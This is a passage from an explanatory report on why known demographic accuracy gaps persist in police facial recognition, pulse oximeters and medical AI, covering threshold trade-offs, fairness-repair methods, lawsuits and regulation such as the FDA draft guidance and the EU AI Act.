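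It is hard to judge how much the police lost through the stricter setting, because the count of potential matches does not separate genuine matches from false ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 of every 99 genuine matches, but the number of police searches with a potential match fell by three quarters. Most of the leads that disappeared may have been false, in which case the forces gave up little of value. Or the images police submit may be so much worse than the laboratory's that many genuine matches also fell below the threshold, leaving real suspects unidentified.

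The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, defended the reversal as a decision to protect the public and said the council had reissued training and guidance so staff would use the existing safeguards.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, but published figures give some clues. According to the Home Office, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting, if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, at which at least a tenth of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a wrong person. CaraComp also reports, from an official inspection, that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. Only 14% of searches had done so at the stricter threshold,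 so the police almost certainly did not use it for most of that year.

### Publication and a new algorithm

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

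By then the Home Office had bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that the new software can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. This is encouraging, but "no significant difference" is a modest standard. The old algorithm met it for false positives at a threshold of 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, because there were too few errors for the laboratory to rule out chance. The effect on people in the database will depend on which setting police choose and how many genuine matches the new software finds at that setting.

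The Home Office planned operational tests of the new algorithm for early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage. This suggests that police were still using the old algorithm during the inspection. The gap that they first closed in 2024 was therefore probably open two years later.

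The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human checks that police had relied on when they returned to the looser threshold. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Staff also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that ICO audits found that police forces complied less well with data protection rules when searching stored images than when using live recognition.

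Nobody knows how many people this has harmed. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but the number of people police questioned after a false match is unknown. The harm is harder to count because police do not always log their searches, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection, so someone could become a suspect without any record of the reason.

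The new algorithm will not by itself prevent another reversal, because the Home Office treats later changes to the settings as a matter of police operational policy. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on 4 November 2026, set out government plans for a law on police use of facial recognition and for an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Parliament has not yet passed such a law.

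## Can a gap be closed without making the system worse for others?

These gaps may persist because they are hard to fix. Some delay would be understandable if a maker could help one group only by making the system worse for another, but whether that is the case depends on the remedy. Changing the alert threshold mostly swaps one kind of error for another, while a better sensor can reduce errors for everyone.

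### Changing the alert level

The oximeter from the earlier examples has a scatter of 2.5 points, with no measurement bias on light skin and readings that average 1.5 points too high on dark skin. The table compares its errors under three alert rules, for a sick patient with a true saturation of 91% and a well patient with 97%.

| Alert level | Sick patients missed, light skin | Sick patients missed, dark skin | False alarms, light skin | False alarms, dark skin |
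|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 for everyone | 11.5% | 27.4% | 11.5% | 3.6% |
| 95.5 for everyone | 3.6% | 11.5% | 27.4% | 11.5% |
| 94 for light skin, 95.5 for dark skin | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Raising the alert level to 95.5 for everyone more than halves the misses on dark skin, but more than a quarter of well patients with light skin now get a false alarm. The gap also remains, because misses on light skin fall too. British police faced a similar trade-off when they set the threshold for facial recognition.

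Separate alert levels close the gap in this example without making the system worse for patients with light skin. Patients with dark skin have far fewer missed cases but get more false alarms than before. To use separate levels, however, the hospital has to know each patient's skin tone and the measurement bias of the model on the patient's finger, and that bias differed even among the five NHS models that Martin and colleagues tested. If a hospital used the 95.5 alert with a model that reads correctly on all skin tones, 27.4% of its well patients with dark skin would get false alarms.

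Separate alert levels also cannot equalise both misses and false alarms across groups if their scatter differs. Benner and colleagues argue that melanin increases scatter because it sits unevenly in the skin, so a slight movement of the clip changes how much of it the light passes through. Suppose the scatter on dark skin is 3 points instead of 2.5. An alert at 95.5 then gives 15.9% misses and 15.9% false alarms. Raising it to 96.1 lowers misses to 11.5%, the same rate as for light skin, but increases false alarms to 21.2%. The five NHS models tended to have this problem too.

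Two levels are also crude because skin tone is continuous, so a small disagreement over a colour chart would change the care of a patient with medium skin. If the device reads 0.75 points high on such a patient and staff class the skin as light, it misses the patient's illness 18.4% of the time. If they class it as dark, the miss rate is 6.7%, but the false alarm rate rises from 6.7% to 18.4%.

### Correcting for skin tone, or for race

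A maker could avoid the jump between groups by putting skin tone into the device's formula. Chan and colleagues proposed a curve with one extra term:

SpO<sub>2</sub> = *aR*² + (*b* + *c*<sub>1</sub>*m*²)*R* + *c*

Here *R* is the ratio of ratios, *m* is the share of the skin's outer layer that is melanin, and the other letters are constants. In their simulation, covering melanin shares from 1% to 43%, the largest error fell from about 47% to about 3%. They calculate that the estimate of *m* must be accurate to within 5%.

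Their constants show why. If the skin has the most melanin they simulated, the true saturation is 90%, and the device's estimate of *m* is one twentieth too low, the formula gives about 91.5%. That error is as large as the one the correction would have to remove from the worst of the five NHS models. Real finger clips are probably less sensitive, since the hospital studies found errors far smaller than 47%. Still, commercial skin tone instruments can give widely different readings for the same person, so a device would need its own carefully calibrated measurement.

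Race is much easier to obtain because it is often already in the patient's record. Jubran and Tobin's 1990 targets for ventilated patients, 92% for white patients and 95% for Black patients, were in effect a correction by race. The main objection is that race is a poor guide to skin colour, which varies widely within each racial category. With race-based alert levels of 94 and 95.5 in the example above, a well Black patient with light skin would get a false alarm 27.4% of the time, and the device would miss a sick white patient with dark skin just as often. A second objection is that the rule treats an error in the device as a characteristic of the patient. It also does not cover people of mixed or unrecorded race.

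Hospitals can answer the objection about sorting by measuring skin tone directly, as is usually suggested, but there is very little data for a good correction. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, covers 44 studies with at least 222,644 participants. Only 11 of the studies measured skin tone, in 2,353 people, or about 1% of the total, and the rest recorded ethnicity. Researchers cannot turn an average error by ethnicity into a correction by skin tone, and would need separate data for each model.

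### Improving the sensor

If a new sensor had no measurement bias on any skin tone and a scatter of 1.5 points, an alert at 94 would give an error rate of 2.3% for all four kinds of patient in the table. Nobody would have to measure skin tone, and patients with light skin would benefit too. Benner and colleagues expect gains of this sort from single-wavelength light, such as laser light.

Building such a sensor poses ordinary engineering problems. The maker has to choose a beam width and intensity that keep the laser from burning the skin. Filters that narrow an LED's light are an alternative, but they are expensive, may still let through more than one wavelength, and work differently depending on the angle of the light. Benner and colleagues describe laser diodes as relatively inexpensive, and add that makers "must be motivated" to develop improved devices, perhaps by regulation.

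### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Suppose the maker of the biased oximeter keeps the alert at 94 for dark skin and lowers it to 92.5 for light skin. The device now misses 27.4% of sick patients in both groups, which closes the gap in missed cases. No patient with dark skin benefits, and the device misses more than twice as many sick patients with light skin as before. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down.

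Software that optimises for equality can close a gap by making the system worse for the group it serves better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and underestimates the risk for Black patients. Developers first relabel some Black patients from low to high risk, choosing those about whom the system is least confident. The system then catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, which is a reasonable trade. At some point, further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, but a gap remains. The developers can close it by relabelling some white patients from high to low risk, so that the system misses more of their cancers.

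Many methods take this last step automatically. They search for the most accurate system that satisfies a rule of equality, and they usually do this by changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups, because that loses the least accuracy. If a system catches 80 of 100 cancers in one group and 60 of 100 in the other, moving both groups to 70 may reduce accuracy less than raising the second group to 80.

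Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. In each test, results improved for the worse-off group but declined for the better-off group. The toolkits usually report only the difference between the groups, so a developer could miss the decline.

Their alternative is to require a minimum performance for every group. Suppose the oximeter may miss at most 11.5% of sick patients in any group. Patients with light skin already meet this limit, so their alert level stays at 94, and only the alert level for patients with dark skin has to change. A minimum does not remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms within the worse-off group, but it gives no reason to harm anyone else.

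In image recognition the problem can be worse, because a fairness method may harm every group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as whether the person wears glasses. Most methods narrowed the gap between men and women, but every existing method lowered accuracy for both.

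They trace this to the size of modern neural networks, which can learn their training images almost perfectly. A rule that requires equal errors on those images then has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where the network generalises less well for one group. A method can still narrow the gap by making the network worse on new images, since equality is easiest to achieve when the network is close to guessing.

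The remedy that worked best in testing was to give the worst-off group more varied training images, generated by blending photographs of similar people. In one test with four groups, defined by sex and by whether the label applied, accuracy for the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with two groups, the blended images slightly improved accuracy both overall and for the worse-off group. The usual measure of unfairness still rose from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the change.

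Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a system by its error on the worst-off group. But accuracy is a risky way to measure that error. Their own method raised accuracy but lowered the share of real cases the network caught, which in a cancer screen would mean more missed cancers. It would be safer to judge a medical system by its miss rate in the worst-off group, with a limit on false alarms. The two papers are not fully independent, because Chris Russell co-wrote both.

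### More weight, or more data, for the under-served group

Developers who have no new images can make the existing ones from the worst-off group count for more in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this on chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from one Boston hospital, using six training methods and four diagnostic tasks. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Two methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group with the largest errors, and DANN trains the network to discard information that reveals a patient's group.

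This result looks more hopeful than the CelebA one. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues trained each method with many settings and kept the best compromises between fairness and performance, while Zietlow and colleagues compared each method with its unmodified starting point.

The repair still came with larger gaps in calibration between groups. A risk score is calibrated if, among patients with a score of 20%, about 20 in 100 have the condition. Among models that flag X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. A doctor could then no longer interpret the same score the same way for a young patient and an old one. This is partly unavoidable because, when a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect system generally cannot have both equal error rates and calibrated scores in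 every group.

Collecting more data from the under-served group does not always help, though it seems the safer choice. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the number of training examples fixed and varied one group's share in steps from 0% to 100%, using chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on old patients whether all or none of its fine-tuning images came from old patients. By contrast, a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training images included none from that source.

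The usual rules of thumb did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. Some that were scarce in the original training data, or on which the model initially did badly, gained almost nothing. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how the network represents the groups before fine-tuning. If it represents images of two groups similarly, what it learns from one applies to the other; otherwise, it needs examples of both. Across their datasets, groups whose representations were further apart did tend to depend more on their share of the data.

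These experiments swapped images from one group for images from another. A company that adds images without removing any has less reason to fear harming other groups. The skin photographs came mostly from white patients, so the experiments provide little evidence about skin tone. Daneshjou and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved on all skin tones, and the most on dark skin, which suggests that skin tone is one of the traits for which more data help.

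### Does a repair last in another hospital?

A repair that works on one hospital's patients may fail at another hospital, or even in another unit of the same hospital. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained in a hospital's general intensive care units to predict, from the first 24 hours of records, whether a patient would stay more than three days. In those units, its accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points between age groups, and adjusting the predictions by age cut this gap to 0.8 points. In the hospital's cardiac units, the gap was 11.4 points with the adjustment and about 7 without it.

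The likely reason is that patients aged 45–64 got worse predictions than others in the general units but better ones in the cardiac units, so a correction in their favour was in the wrong direction there. The model uses health records, not images, but an alert level tuned to one oximeter would fail on another for the same reason.

A system with a small gap where it was developed can also have a large one elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from 17 US sites. On other cases from the same service, the rate at which its top three predictions included the right condition differed by only 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it differed by 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of conditions and, at least for some diagnoses, sent more photographs each. Most methods for keeping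 a system fair in a new place assume that only one of these factors changes.

Yang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they tested their Boston models on X-rays from other hospitals. Overall performance carried over well, but fairness did so less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of task and patient trait, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. In the other eight, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well, and the correlation was almost perfect for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs.

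They also looked for a better way to choose a model without seeing the new hospital's data. Models that retained the least information about patients' age, sex and race had smaller gaps elsewhere than models chosen for their small gap in Boston. This rule is useful but has limits, since sex, for instance, affects breast cancer risk.

Later work partly supports and partly qualifies these warnings. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a low-compute repair for chest X-ray models that retrains only the final stage of the network. The repair narrowed gaps by sex, age and race on images from Stanford, where the model came from, and on the Boston images, while overall performance held steady or improved. So a repair can work at another hospital without making the system worse for other groups. However, the evidence comes from two large American hospitals, and some groups had few patients.

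*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, concludes that success on a developer's own test data does not show that a repair will hold elsewhere, and that a test on another hospital's old records is still weaker evidence than a test on new patients. Such tests are rare. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that identifies which view of a fetus a scan shows. Only 27 tested the software on data from a new hospital, and 11 compared its accuracy between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant gaps of more than five points. None of the 78 had tested a repair on new patients.

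### How much does technical difficulty explain?

Technical difficulty explains much of why the gap persists in oximeters that people already own. Their hardware is fixed, so the remaining options are to change alert levels or apply corrections that depend on the model and on a good measurement of skin tone. Difficulty explains much less about new oximeters. Most of the 34 models in the laboratory comparison did not read higher on dark skin, so makers could evidently build such devices with existing technology. As far as Jubran and Tobin knew, no maker had tried the remedy they proposed in 1990. If so, difficulty is not why the problem went unsolved, though it may still be hard to solve.

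In facial analysis, three companies sharply reduced the gap within months and became more accurate overall, so difficulty explains almost none of the original gap. Matching faces is harder, but a few algorithms have done it without a detectable gap in false positives.

Technical difficulty is most convincing as an explanation for persistent gaps in dermatology AI and pedestrian detection. Developers can narrow a skin tone gap on one set of images, but it may not stay narrow in another clinic, and cancers on dark skin are so rare that checking takes years. Children are small and easily hidden, and no published method has closed the age gap in detecting them. But even in these fields, difficulty doesn't explain why measurements are missing. A company can count its misses by age or skin tone, and publish the count with its uncertainty, long before it knows how to reduce the misses.

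## Who has a reason to close a known gap, and who can make them?

Counting misses by group costs a company money, and the company has to explain a bad result to customers. Whether it does the count anyway depends on who else would gain from a fix and what power they have over the company.

### What each party gains or loses

The maker has to pay up front to close a gap. BodiMetrics, a Californian company that sells wearable health monitors, sought FDA clearance for a smart ring and recruited a test group in which a third of the people had darker skin, about twice the share the FDA recommended. Its founder, Neil Friedman, said the extra testing took "a lot more money", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oakland clinic gets medical device maker to disclose risk* (2024). A maker that advertises a fix also seems to admit that its older models needed one. The maker earns back what it spent only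 if buyers prefer the better device or a regulator stops the sale of worse ones.

Hospitals have the most influence over oximeter makers, since they and other health facilities accounted for 82% of the market's revenue in 2020, according to Undark. A hospital with accurate oximeters would treat some patients sooner. But when a reading is wrong, the hospital records a longer stay or a readmission without attributing it to the oximeter.

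Police forces have an incentive not to close the gap, because a strict threshold gives them fewer leads, while a false match mostly harms the person whose photograph came up. That helps explain why they went back to the looser setting within a month in 2024. A company that runs a fleet of vans pays for crashes through repairs and insurance premiums, so it wants brakes that work, but it has no figures on how well they work for children.

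If a regulator requires a new test that causes a shortage, hospitals complain within weeks. But if it allows the sale of a device with a hidden gap, years may pass before anyone notices, and by then many others share the blame.

Health insurers pay for the complications of a missed illness, but they also save the cost of treating it. An American insurer that never receives a claim for sleep apnoea treatment saves money now, and the patient may have another insurer by the time heart disease develops. Car insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when a customer hits someone. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes safety ratings. When the institute first rated the headlights of midsize cars in 2016, one of 82 systems earned the top grade. About half of the systems it tests now do. That suggests carmakers respond to public ratings, though none of the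 institute's ratings compares performance across groups of pedestrians.

Clinicians want accurate results but seldom choose the device, and many have not heard of the problem. Noha Aboelata, a doctor who runs a clinic in Oakland, California, told the Los Angeles Times in 2024, "I'm still talking to people every week who don't know about it." Drivers choose their cars, but pedestrians suffer the injuries when a car fails to detect them.

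Patients and pedestrians have the most to gain from closing a gap but the least influence over whether it is closed. A hospital patient did not choose the oximeter and cannot tell that it is reading high.

### Why a better device may not sell

Suppose two companies offer a hospital similar oximeters. One reads 1.5 points high on dark skin and costs $200. The other has no gap and costs $230, because its maker paid for better LEDs and a larger test. In a test on ten volunteers, only two of them dark-skinned, the first has an A<sub>RMS</sub> of 2.6 and the second 2.5. The purchasing manager sees nearly identical scores and buys the cheaper one. The second company then has little reason to spend money again on an improvement its customers can't see. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay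 extra for the good ones, and sellers withdraw them.

Makers do advertise their results, but the claims conflict. Undark reports that Medtronic, citing an independent study, says its Nellcor N-595 performs better on dark skin than Masimo's Radical 7. Masimo says its devices have no significant gap, and early results from the INSPIRE hospital study support that claim. Roots Community Health Center's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed in a lawsuit brought by Aboelata's clinic, cites a laboratory study of people with dark skin and weak blood flow. When true saturation was below 88%, a Masimo oximeter showed 92% or more in about 30% of readings, against about 8% for a Nellcor device. A hospital buyer would need specialist knowledge to reconcile these results.

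Under the FDA's 2025 draft, an oximeter maker that showed comparable performance across skin tones could print a statement on the label, and the agency would add the device to a public list on its website. The FDA expects some models already on sale to qualify without significant changes to hardware or software, and it intends to review these relabelling requests within 30 days. The California Attorney General (2025) supported the list in a letter to the agency, arguing that health professionals in the state had repeatedly asked which oximeters to use and could order from it.

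A list would let the maker of the $230 device prove its advantage, but it would name only the models that passed. According to Al-Faruque, the American Medical Association objected that the draft guidance does not require makers to disclose where their products perform worse. A model could be missing from the list because it failed or because its maker never applied. Hospitals could still give makers a reason to apply by insisting on listed models, but there is no list yet because the guidance is still a draft.

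### Harm that does not return as a cost

The California Attorney General's letter cites an estimate that oximeters gave 80,000 wrong readings of low oxygen in a single year in the US veterans' health system. If even a small share of these delayed treatment, the harm was considerable, but any one patient would find it very hard to bring a claim against a manufacturer.

To win a lawsuit, the patient would need proof that the oximeter reading was wrong at the time. That requires an arterial sample taken within minutes of the reading, and a reassuring reading gives clinicians a reason not to take one. The patient would also have to show that earlier treatment would have made a difference. If 10 of 100 such patients would die with timely treatment and 12 would die with delayed treatment, the oximeter has caused two deaths, but nobody can tell which two. For each of the 12 families, the chance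 that the delay was responsible is one in six. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm, so all 12 families would lose and the maker would pay nothing.

Clearance through the 510(k) route does not by itself prevent patients from suing a device's manufacturer under state law. In 1996 the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue Medtronic over a pacemaker cleared this way.

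The same industry faces large payouts when the injured party is a company or a shareholder. A US jury awarded Masimo $634 million because Apple had infringed its oximetry patent, and *Apple ordered to pay Masimo $184M in interest on patent damages* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a court has since added $184 million in interest. Masimo's investors accused the company of exaggerating its financial projections and obtained nearly $33.8 million, according to *Masimo's $33.8 Million Investor Settlement Gets Court Sendoff* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). These cases involved different laws and are not evidence about whether any oximeter is accurate. But a patent owner can count the infringing products and an investor can point to a share price, while a patient whose low oxygen level was missed usually has no record of it.

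### What the Roots lawsuit won

Aboelata founded Roots Community Health Center, whose patients are mostly Black. After learning of the research on oximeters and skin tone, Aboelata urged the FDA to act, and the clinic's lawyers wrote to companies that made or sold the devices in California. None replied, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Roots sued in November 2023. Oza (2024), in *Fingertip oxygen sensors can fail on dark skin*, calls the suit the first against oximeter manufacturers.

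The amended complaint of January 2024 names 13 companies, including Masimo, Medtronic, GE HealthCare, CVS and Walgreens. It avoids having to prove individual harm by relying on California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising. For oximeters with FDA clearance, Roots argued that instructions that leave out the error are misleading, which makes the device "misbranded" and its sale unlawful. One manual from ChoiceMMed, which also made two of the five models the NHS sent to covid patients, listed several causes of wrong readings but not dark skin. A Medtronic manual mentioned dark skin, but not that the readings tend to be too high.

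Roots objected to advertising such as "VERY ACCURATE" for oximeters without clearance. It also argued that a disclaimer about medical use made no difference, because shops displayed the devices beside covid supplies.

Roots asked the court to stop sales in California until the devices read accurately on dark skin or carried an adequate warning. It also wanted the companies to inform people who had already bought one. It did not seek damages. A warning label costs far less than a redesign, so a company could meet the main demand without improving its product.

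The settlements followed that route. In October 2024 Medtronic agreed to give its California hospital customers labels and brochures saying that readings can be falsely high on darker skin, and Roots dropped its claims. Veridian, Gurin and Zewa, which sell to consumers, agreed to add labels. The companies did not disclose the full terms, according to MedTech Dive. As of November 2024, the case was continuing against eight other defendants, including CVS, Walgreens and GE HealthCare.

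The suit therefore changed what some buyers in one state are told, but it is not known to have changed how any oximeter reads. Medtronic announced its Nell-EQ processor in 2026, but the published settlement terms do not mention a new device, and the work probably began before the settlement because designing and testing a processor takes years. The closest thing to a change in what shops sell came from NuvoMed, a distributor outside the case. Roots left NuvoMed's oximeters out of the suit because the company had stopped distributing them and had put warnings on its remaining stock. The complaint does not give NuvoMed's reasons.

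### Political pressure

Also in November 2023, the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia wrote to the FDA. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Urges FDA to Address Concerns about Dangerous Pulse Oximeter Inaccuracies* (2023), they asked the agency to require warning labels on oximeters and on other devices that use oximeter readings, to advise health workers about the risk, and to review its advisers' recommendations faster. MD+DI's *25 Attorney Generals Write Open Letter to FDA on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy* reports that they also asked for rules requiring demographically diverse trials of devices already approved.

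The letter may have hastened the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025. But before it arrived, the FDA had already held its first advisory meeting and made the draft a priority for the fiscal year that had begun a month earlier. The draft recommends better labels and tests but requires neither. In March 2025 California's attorney general wrote again and called further delay "unconscionable", but the guidance was still a draft 19 months later.

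In 2021, British ministers ordered an independent review of equity in medical devices, chaired by the public health professor Margaret Whitehead. The review, published in March 2024, found extensive evidence that oximeters perform worse on darker skin. The reviewers had no NHS studies showing that this had affected care, but they considered the American evidence of harm serious enough to act on. They recommended that the regulator demand sufficient data on darker skin before approving new oximeters, and they called for more varied skin images for training AI.

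The government broadly accepted the findings and said the regulator was now asking applicants to describe how they would address bias in new devices. A maker could answer that request without meeting any limit on the gap.

The clearest sign that any pressure has influenced products is in the makers' 2026 announcements. Medtronic compared Nell-EQ's accuracy with the threshold in the FDA's draft, and Philips gave a figure for the difference between light and dark skin. Both companies expected buyers or reviewers to ask for such figures. The draft is not in force, but it probably did more to create that expectation than the letters or the lawsuit, because only the draft set a numerical threshold.

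### A duty on hospitals

US law also puts a duty on the institutions that use these tools. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, a 2024 rule applied it to "patient care decision support tools", which include software and even paper triage flowcharts. Hospitals had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find tools that use race or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

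This fits a formula that adds a term for Black patients, as older estimates of kidney function did, but it fits the cases in this report less well. Neither an oximeter nor a program that classifies photographs of moles takes the patient's race as an input. If such tools discriminate, it is because the same input produces a larger error for one group. The general ban on discrimination may still cover them, but a hospital that searched only for tools with race as an input would miss them.

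In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule, including the section on decision tools, remains in force. The American College of Radiology cited changed priorities, deleted compliance resources and a reorganisation of the health department as reasons to be unsure how officials would enforce it. No product is known to have changed because of the rule.

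A hospital can meet this duty only if it knows how its tools perform, and that is about to become harder to find out. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it supplies, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the facts include the population the tool is meant for, the data it was trained on and how well it performs. People call these summaries model cards.

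The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed abolishing the cards in December 2025. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI and said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (2026) argues that without the cards, health providers would find it much harder to comply with anti-discrimination law.

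The office dropped some of its other proposed cuts, removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of 34. But Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule of October 2026 still eliminates the model cards. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026. After that, hospitals will still have to check their tools for discrimination, but software companies will no longer have to supply the information in the model cards.

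### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to train and test it on data that are sufficiently representative of the people it is meant for, and to examine those data for biases that could affect health, safety or rights. The maker must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. The Act lets makers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which removes one common excuse for not measuring gaps.

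These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as many kinds of facial recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The duties therefore can't have changed any product yet, though a company planning a launch for 2028 has reason to collect the data now.

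Even then, the Act will cover these cases unevenly. It is likely to cover software that diagnoses skin cancer. A simple pulse oximeter probably does not count as AI, because it applies a fixed formula. Separate vehicle-approval law governs cars, and the British police are outside the EU. Systems on the market before the deadline generally come under the new duties only if their design later changes significantly.

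### Purchasing rules and research money

A large buyer can demand results by group without waiting for a law. The British review recommended that the NHS's national purchasing body do this for optical devices by setting a minimum equity standard that companies must meet before bidding. Such a rule would have mattered in the pandemic, when the NHS sent patients five oximeter models whose results by skin tone did not come out until 2026.

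DERM, Skin Analytics' skin cancer software, is the best example of a buyer's condition that matches a product feature. NICE wanted human review for patients with black or brown skin, and the company's platform can arrange that review automatically. The condition doesn't change the software's error rate, but it shows that a health service can set terms for one group of patients without refusing the product to everyone.

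A group of lawyers and researchers that included Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School argued in *JAMA* in December 2024 that no single party, including the FDA, can solve the oximeter problem. According to Undark, they proposed combining market incentives, stronger regulation and a requirement that health providers adopt improved devices. The requirement would address the replacement problem by making hospitals retire old monitors sooner. Nobody has tried it, so its cost is unknown.

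All these measures depend on someone finding the gap first, and in the four cases that was usually a hospital doctor or a university researcher, often with public money. That money has become less certain. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, cancelled large numbers of grants that officials associated with diversity and equity. A federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful in June, but in August the Supreme Court let most of them stand while the case continued. Undark reported that some researchers who study oximeters and skin tone feared for their funding. Cuts to such research could leave more gaps unreported.

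### Would reporting by group do harm?

Some companies and officials believe, with some evidence, that requiring companies to test and report by group delays useful products and makes them more expensive. BodiMetrics found the wider testing costly. ONC expects its whole deregulatory rule to save about $1.5 billion in compliance costs, though the model cards account for only part of that. The industry groups AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association warned of shortages if every oximeter had to go through a 150-person study.

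The burden is also heavier for small companies. In an invented example, if such a study cost $1 million, a company that sold 200,000 oximeters would need to add $5 to the price of each to cover it, while a company that sold 4,000 would need to add $250. A rule meant to improve the market could therefore leave only two or three large firms in it.

AdvaMed's best argument, in Al-Faruque's account, is that if the FDA's tests become much more expensive, more companies may avoid them by selling their oximeters as wellness products. Home users would then get more devices that no regulator has checked. This is plausible, since most over-the-counter oximeters already lack clearance. However, the exemption for wellness products causes the problem as much as the test does. In 2024 the FDA's advisers recommended that over-the-counter oximeters meet the same requirements as prescription ones, according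 to MedTech Dive. That would stop companies from avoiding the tests this way, but it might remove the cheapest devices from shops.

The evidence for delay is weaker than the evidence for cost. The Johns Hopkins count of FDA summaries averages about 24 a year from 1996 to 2012 and about 30 a year from 2016 to 2024, so the flow of new oximeters did not slow after the FDA first recommended including people with dark skin. But that recommendation was mild and voluntary, so these counts are weak evidence of whether a compulsory study of 150 people would cause delay.

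Much of the dispute confuses the duty to prove that a device has no important gap with the duty to publish whatever results by group its maker already has. Proving it takes a large study, for the statistical reasons behind the FDA's figure of 150, but publishing existing results costs almost nothing. DermaSensor already had its results by skin type when it applied for authorisation, so publishing them required no new patients.

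Subgroup figures based on few cases can mislead. A buyer who read that DermaSensor's miss rate was twice as high on darker skin might reject the device over a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that published no figures would then look better than one that did. The remedy is to require every maker to publish its figures, with the number of cases and the margin of error.

ONC's objection that nobody had shown the model cards to be useful to clinicians is harder to dismiss. The cards had been required for less than a year when the office proposed removing them, which is too short a time to show much, but their defenders had no study showing a benefit. The argument for the cards is that buyers cannot choose a better product unless they can see how products differ.

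### The four cases side by side

The table shows how long a corrected product took to appear after the first clear report to the companies or the public. A product counts as corrected if its maker says it is, because independent tests exist only for facial analysis.

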